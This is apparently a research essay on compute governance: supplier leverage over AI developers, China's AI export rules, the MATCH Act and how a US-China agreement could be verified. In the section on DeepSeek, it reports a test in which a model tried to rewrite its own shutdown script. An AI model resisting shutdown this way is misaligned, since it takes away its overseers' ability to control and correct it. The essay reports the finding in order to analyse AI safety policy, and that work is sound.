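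The answer would depend largely on what the supplier asked for. Beijing might object to American inspectors but not to a developer blocking help with biological weapons, which Beijing has its own reasons to prevent. The burden would then come mainly from how the supplier enforced the safeguard, and a less intrusive method could reduce it.

Beijing could also pressure the suppliers. Clayton and colleagues note that China threatens to restrict rare earths to extend its influence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, describes how a country with a near-monopoly on refining such materials can use export licences as leverage. If Beijing withheld materials from any company that attached conditions to its chips, the supplier might drop the safeguards.

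The alternative is to bargain with the government. In another paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare pressure on firms with pressure on governments. A coercing country gives up some of its advantage when it targets a government, but that government may influence domestic firms that the coercer can't easily reach. A developer that trains only on Huawei chips is one such firm.

### When a developer expects a later cut-off

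U is fixed in the model, but a developer can increase it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e of outside compute and 400,000 from a US-aligned supplier. If it is sure of keeping the supplier's chips, doubling its outside compute raises its total from 500,000 to 600,000, which is worth 0.18a. If it is sure to lose them, the same investment doubles the compute it will have left, which is worth 0.69a. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a cut-off, the investment is worth 0.44a, or 2.4 times as much as with a secure supply.

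Once fear of a cut-off has led the developer to make that investment, its outside share is 33 per cent instead of 20, so the supplier can ask less of it even if the cut-off never comes.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies and officials have reacted this way. Farrell and Newman say an American decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, appears to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips. More recently, Clayton and colleagues used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls with more domestic research and development. Companies' statements to investors are weaker evidence than their actual production, but Huawei's rising output fits the same pattern.

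Clayton and colleagues also expect a threat to stop supplies to give companies a reason to move production home. A reward such as aid would affect their plans less, because refusing it leaves them no worse off than before. Suppliers might therefore do better to offer extra chips in return for safeguards than to threaten to cut off the chips a developer already relies on. The difference would shrink over time as the developer came to depend on the extra chips too.

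A supplier can also reduce the fear by promising to ask for less. In the basic model of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, every country cuts itself off from the dominant power to escape coercion, and all of them end up worse off. If the dominant power can credibly limit its demands, countries stay in its network and both sides gain. A chip supplier could publish a short list of safeguards and promise not to add unrelated demands. But it can't make promises for the US government, which has changed its export rules often.

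### When suppliers undercut one another

Any supplier that drops the conditions adds to the outside pool. Suppose a developer has 50,000 H100e of its own, and the main cloud providers offer it 500,000 more. Its outside share is 9 per cent, so it would accept even the most burdensome safeguards in the first table. A smaller provider then offers 100,000 H100e with no conditions. The developer could now use 150,000 of a possible 650,000 H100e without conditions, so its outside share rises to 23 per cent. It would then refuse the main providers' terms, although the smaller provider controls only a sixth of the compute on offer.

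Each supplier has a reason to require less than its rivals, because a customer choosing between two similar services will pick the one with fewer conditions. If every supplier did this, the safeguards would eventually disappear. A government could prevent this by imposing the same conditions on all suppliers, but the important ones are in several countries. Farrell and Newman find that when hubs are spread over a few states, those states may need to act together, and that the United States and its allies can cut a country off from financial messaging only while they agree.

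The present chip shortage makes undercutting less tempting. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it too, as Clayton and colleagues point out, and a provider that drops a customer loses its payments. While chips are scarce, the provider can quickly rent the same machines to someone else. If supply catches up with demand after 2027, the provider will have idle machines and be more willing to overlook a customer's missing safeguards.

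Cooperating suppliers can also threaten to withhold more than chips. Clayton and colleagues argue that threats work better when they cover several things the target needs. A group of US cloud companies could, for example, also refuse to host a developer's services for its foreign customers. If losing those services cost the developer as much as *a*, the critical share for the costliest safeguards would rise from 14 to 37 per cent.

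### The best-supplied developer

Using a national average can lead us to expect developers to accept a supplier's conditions when the most important one will refuse. Suppose fourteen developers own the 3.5 million H100e in the outside pool. One has 0.9 million, about a quarter of the total, and the others have 0.2 million each. These holdings are invented because no public source lists what each Chinese developer has. Suppliers offer each developer 0.4 million H100e in return for safeguards with a critical share of 50 per cent.

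| | Outside compute (million H100e) | Offered (million H100e) | Outside share | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% | Refuses |
| Each of the other thirteen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | Accepts |
| All fourteen together | 3.5 | 5.6 | 38% | Would accept |

The national figure is well below 50 per cent, and thirteen of the fourteen developers accept the supplier's conditions. But protection against misuse is only as strong as the safeguards of the least careful capable developer, which here is the one that refuses, and it has the most compute.

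The supplier could try to win over the largest developer with a bigger offer. The smallest offer that works is

C = U × (e^(k/a) − 1).

With the middle safeguards, the supplier would have to offer another 0.9 million H100e, which would cost the developer about $29 billion at the $32,000 per H100e that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan. With the most burdensome safeguards, the offer would have to be 5.7 million H100e, costing more than $180 billion, which is probably more than any Chinese developer could afford. The model also leaves out this price, so the developer would be less willing to accept than the formula implies.

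Chip quality also matters. If the largest developer's own chips were only half as efficient in training as the supplier's, its 0.9 million H100e would count as 0.45 million, and its outside share would fall from 69 to 53 per cent. The developer would still refuse the supplier's conditions, but only narrowly. Better software, like that the Shenzhen engineers wrote for Ascend chips, could reverse that reduction without more chips.

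The logarithm may also make the developers look more alike than they are. Suppose a developer cares only about completing the 5 × 10^26-operation run described earlier, which takes about 580,000 H100e in total at 40 per cent utilisation. The largest developer in the table can already complete it, so it would gain nothing from the supplier's chips and would refuse any safeguards. Each of the others needs those chips to complete the run and would accept almost any safeguards to get them.

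A smaller developer may refuse before a larger one if the safeguards would burden it more, for instance because its business depends on publishing its models. Its refusal does little harm if it has too little compute to train a dangerous model in time. By the earlier estimates, matching a leader's capability within a year takes 15,000 to 48,000 H100s for the final run. If a developer can use a quarter of its chips for that run, it needs 60,000 to 190,000 in total. An offer of 400,000 H100e would be just enough to make a developer with 60,000 chips accept even the most burdensome safeguards, while one with 190,000 would accept the moderately burdensome ones but not the most burdensome.

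If Beijing put the whole pool under one developer, suppliers would have to offer another 3.5 million H100e to secure the middle safeguards, about nine times what they offered each developer in the example. Concentrating the chips would therefore allow China larger training runs and make the developer much harder for suppliers to influence.

Google, an American company, is the best-supplied developer. It had 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than the entire outside pool a year later, so suppliers' leverage over it depends on how much it needs new chips. If new chips would let it double its compute in a year, its existing chips would be half of the total, and it would accept the middle safeguards to keep growing. If new chips would add only 20 per cent, its existing chips would be 83 per cent of the total, and it would refuse any safeguards that took up more than about a sixth of that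 total.

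## Who else could impose safeguards on the outside pool?

Almost all of the outside pool is in China, so the Chinese government could impose safeguards on it more directly than anyone else. But its current rules do little to restrict how foreigners use a Chinese model after downloading it. Cutting off the supply of foreign chipmaking tools would shrink the pool but wouldn't change how anyone trains a model. An agreement between the United States and China could limit the pool and impose safeguards on it, but inspectors probably couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

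### Beijing's own chokepoint

Chinese chipmaking depends on a few companies, chiefly Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. Beijing could order Huawei to supply only developers that adopt safeguards, much as Washington could order Nvidia to. Unlike a foreign supplier, Beijing could also regulate the developers directly, which would cover models they train on smuggled Nvidia chips.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government can certainly stop companies from publishing model weights. The government let DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish their leading models, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

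China's binding rules on generative AI are most developed for services hosted inside the country, especially on censorship and monitoring. The main regulation, from 2023, covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so it does not apply to someone who runs a downloaded model in another country.

A newer measure does concern foreigners. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some related to large models and AI agents. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

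A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aims of China's revised technology export controls include keeping dangerous tools from non-state groups and keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The first aim is similar to the purpose of a supplier's safeguards. But the controls are lightest on the usual ways of getting a Chinese model.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
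|---|---|
| Through a website, app or paid online connection | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Exempt |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence, with almost immediate approval |
| On servers abroad, installed for the customer | Controlled, with automatic licences for lower-risk cases |

Officials could still block a release if they decided that the ban on malicious-code technology covered a general-purpose model, but it is unclear whether they would.

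Developers already have to register before they transfer or license the listed technologies abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. Registration gives Beijing a checkpoint before publication, but the form mainly covers the exporter, the technology, the recipient, the intended use and the price, which don't show whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

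### Planned laws and loss of control

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards covering every stage of an AI system's life. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that reports of the plan gave no timetable. Standards for the development stage could do more than the existing rules because they would apply before release and so protect users and potential victims everywhere.

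Official Chinese warnings about AI have also become stronger. In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

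These warnings are mostly about AI escaping human control rather than people misusing it. A law based on them might require developers to test whether a model resists shutdown, but a model could pass that test and still help someone make a pathogen.

DeepSeek has gone further than the law requires. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a company policy from 3 December that requires separate approvals for a model's online service and its open release. Separate approvals matter because a downloaded model comes without the developer's filters. In tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without such filters and 12 per cent with them.

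DeepSeek will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest model that people can already download and with leading closed models. If it uses the comparison with downloadable models to measure added risk, one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. DeepSeek could then reason that releasing a similar model would add little risk.

### Would Beijing protect foreigners?

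Beijing gains a good deal from open models. Webster points out that they spread Chinese technology around the world and undercut expensive American services. They also help start-ups that have too few chips to serve many users themselves. Most victims of misuse might be abroad, so Beijing could decide that the benefits outweigh the harm.

But pathogens and malicious code spread across borders, so China would not be safe from a model released for foreigners. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could lead to a crackdown, but doubts that fear of domestic dissidents will, because the state already monitors the internet closely. Beijing may act only after an attack has hurt China, when users everywhere already have the weights.

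The Chinese government could therefore impose all the conditions a supplier could, and enforce them better, if it chose to. But its current and draft rules do very little of what a supplier's conditions would do to prevent misuse by foreign users.

### What the MATCH Act would change

Chinese chip factories still rely on foreign machines for lithography, for depositing and etching thin layers, and for inspecting the results. They also need foreign engineers to maintain many of these machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict both the machines and the maintenance.

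The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) has two layers. The first would ban sales of all immersion DUV lithography machines, and of tools that make the vertical connections in stacked chips such as HBM, to almost any factory in China. The second would deny a much wider range of equipment and servicing to plants that make advanced chips, and to any plant belonging to certain companies, including Huawei. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists SMIC and CXMT among the companies the act targets. Existing foreign-owned factories would be exempt.

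Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If the Netherlands or Japan did not, the United States would extend its own rules to their machines, mainly on the grounds that the machines contain American parts or technology. The dates below assume that the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 with its original deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies list the machines and factories | 60 days | 1 March 2027 |
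| Allies match the controls, or US rules extend to them | 150 days | 30 May 2027 |
| Latest date with the single permitted delay | 240 days | 28 August 2027 |
| Law expires | 5 years | End of 2031 |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had weakened one important provision, so that ASML and other toolmakers could service restricted machines in China with US permission, which the original text would have refused.

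### How quickly would a cut-off bite?

A ban on new machines would affect only factories that are still expanding, while a ban on servicing would also reduce what existing factories make. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. But if US officials approve most servicing requests, output from existing machines may hardly fall. Chinese firms could also stockpile machines and parts before the deadline, a risk noted in the bill.

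CXMT would probably be affected before SMIC. SMIC has spare capacity, so it could lose many machines and still make enough processors if it prioritized AI chips. But CXMT has to more than triple its HBM production between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 to meet the forecast in Epoch AI's model. That would require many more tools for stacked memory, unless CXMT already has them in storage or can buy them from Chinese toolmakers.

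If the cut-off halved Chinese chip production from 2028 to 2030, the outside pool in the middle forecast would shrink by 5.9 million H100e, from 17.9 million to about 12 million. At 20 per cent utilisation, the pool could still support ten developers, down from 15, each doing a run of 5 × 10^26 operations alongside their other work.

Restricting chipmaking tools is a poor way to enforce safeguards on a particular model, because existing chips would keep working. If Moonshot published a dangerous model, Washington could refuse to let ASML repair SMIC's machines. Moonshot would keep all its chips, but as SMIC's output eventually fell, Huawei's other customers would get fewer, including any with good safeguards. By then, users would have had the model for months or years.

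Washington could instead bargain with Beijing, permitting servicing for as long as the Chinese government required safeguards from its developers. Beijing would still be the one imposing the safeguards. The weaker version of the bill leaves more room for such a deal than a complete ban would.

### Objections from Europe and China's EUV effort

European governments object to the bill because it would impose US policy on them. The Dutch government calls it unacceptable "long-arm" jurisdiction, and the EU's trade commissioner says allies should settle export controls by consultation (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). China provides about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. Supporters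 can answer that, without matching controls, China can buy from other countries what American firms may not sell. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill is meant to close this gap.

ASML also argues that a cut-off would speed up China's development of its own tools, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The bill is meant to prevent this by also restricting sales to Chinese toolmakers, so they would gain buyers but lose access to foreign parts. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. ASML may be right, but it has a large financial interest in the answer.

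The hardest tool to replace is the EUV machine. Epoch AI does not expect China's own EUV effort to succeed until after 2030, and even with a first working machine, China would still be far from having enough to equip a factory. On the dates above, the MATCH Act would expire at the end of 2031. Congress might therefore have to decide whether to renew it just as China's first EUV machines were reducing its value.

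### What a US–China agreement would have to cover

Donald Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of their meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes. An agreement strong enough to replace suppliers' conditions would need three parts:

- safeguards on declared chips, with checks that developers follow them
- a limit on undeclared chips
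- a way to look for chips above that limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals for doing this and think the first part is technically manageable. Inspectors could work inside declared data centres, use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a training job to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, the operator could switch the site off. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that measuring total compute would not be enough. A safeguard against misuse would be especially hard to check that way, because two training runs of the same size can produce one model that refuses to help with a bioweapon and another that does not.

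New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. This is true in China too, if Beijing lets inspectors into SMIC and CXMT. Faisal reports that another measure in the defence bill would require location tracking or inventory checks for American chips sold abroad. Nvidia has said it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

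Chips already in use would be the hardest to bring under safeguards. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of about 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million have an identified owner. They think most of the rest can be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is close to the estimate of 1.0 to 1.3 million smuggled H100e in China. Even if Beijing negotiated in good faith, it might not know where all of these chips were, and their owners would have good reason not to tell it.

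### How much hidden compute could an agreement tolerate?

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the amount of training each site could do in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden site (H100e) | Approximate power | What an observer could see | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10^23 |
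| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 3.5 × 10^26 |

Inspectors should find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e unless they are deliberately concealed. But that figure rests on a single test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. If a government is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Power use may not reveal these sites either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce.

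In 100 days, a hidden site of 10,000 H100e could do more than three times the computation of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 training run. By the earlier formula, it could match a 5 × 10^26-operation model about 14 to 29 months after the leader. A site of 100,000 could do so in two to four months.

Four of the proposals, all from 2025, set a specific limit on the size of a training run: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. Converting these limits into numbers of chips shows how much compute could stay hidden under each proposal before someone could secretly break its ban.

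| Proposal | Largest run allowed (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Largest cluster allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 | 290 | |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 2,900 | |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 290,000 | 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 290,000 | 100,000 H100s |

The first proposal would also monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. It would be the safest if everyone obeyed, but a cheat could break its training limit with 290 chips, far too few to detect by satellite. The last two would be much easier to enforce, but they would allow licensed runs twice the size of the 5 × 10^26 example, so safety would depend mostly on the safeguards attached to those licences.

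A cheat could also scatter chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a large operation would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Some technicians might report it, especially if the agreement protected whistleblowers, and either country could demand to inspect suspicious sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a method from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors check a building against its plans for hidden rooms. These methods are better at detecting large covert operations than 290 chips in a warehouse.

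Any fixed limit would also become less effective over time, because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year. The limit would have to fall too, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites, unless the agreement also slowed research into more efficient training.

Both governments would have to accept that some compute might stay hidden. Washington may find that easier if the alternative is a race. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. They use this argument to justify tighter controls, but it is also a reason to want an agreement. Beijing would also have to open its factories and data centres to inspectors from a country that is trying to limit China's chip supply.

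The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 ran into a similar difficulty when the two sides could not agree on how much inspection to require. War on the Rocks argues that the numbers they proposed reflected political judgements about acceptable uncertainty more than technical findings. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. An AI agreement could have a similar gap if it covered declared data centres and large sites but not small ones.
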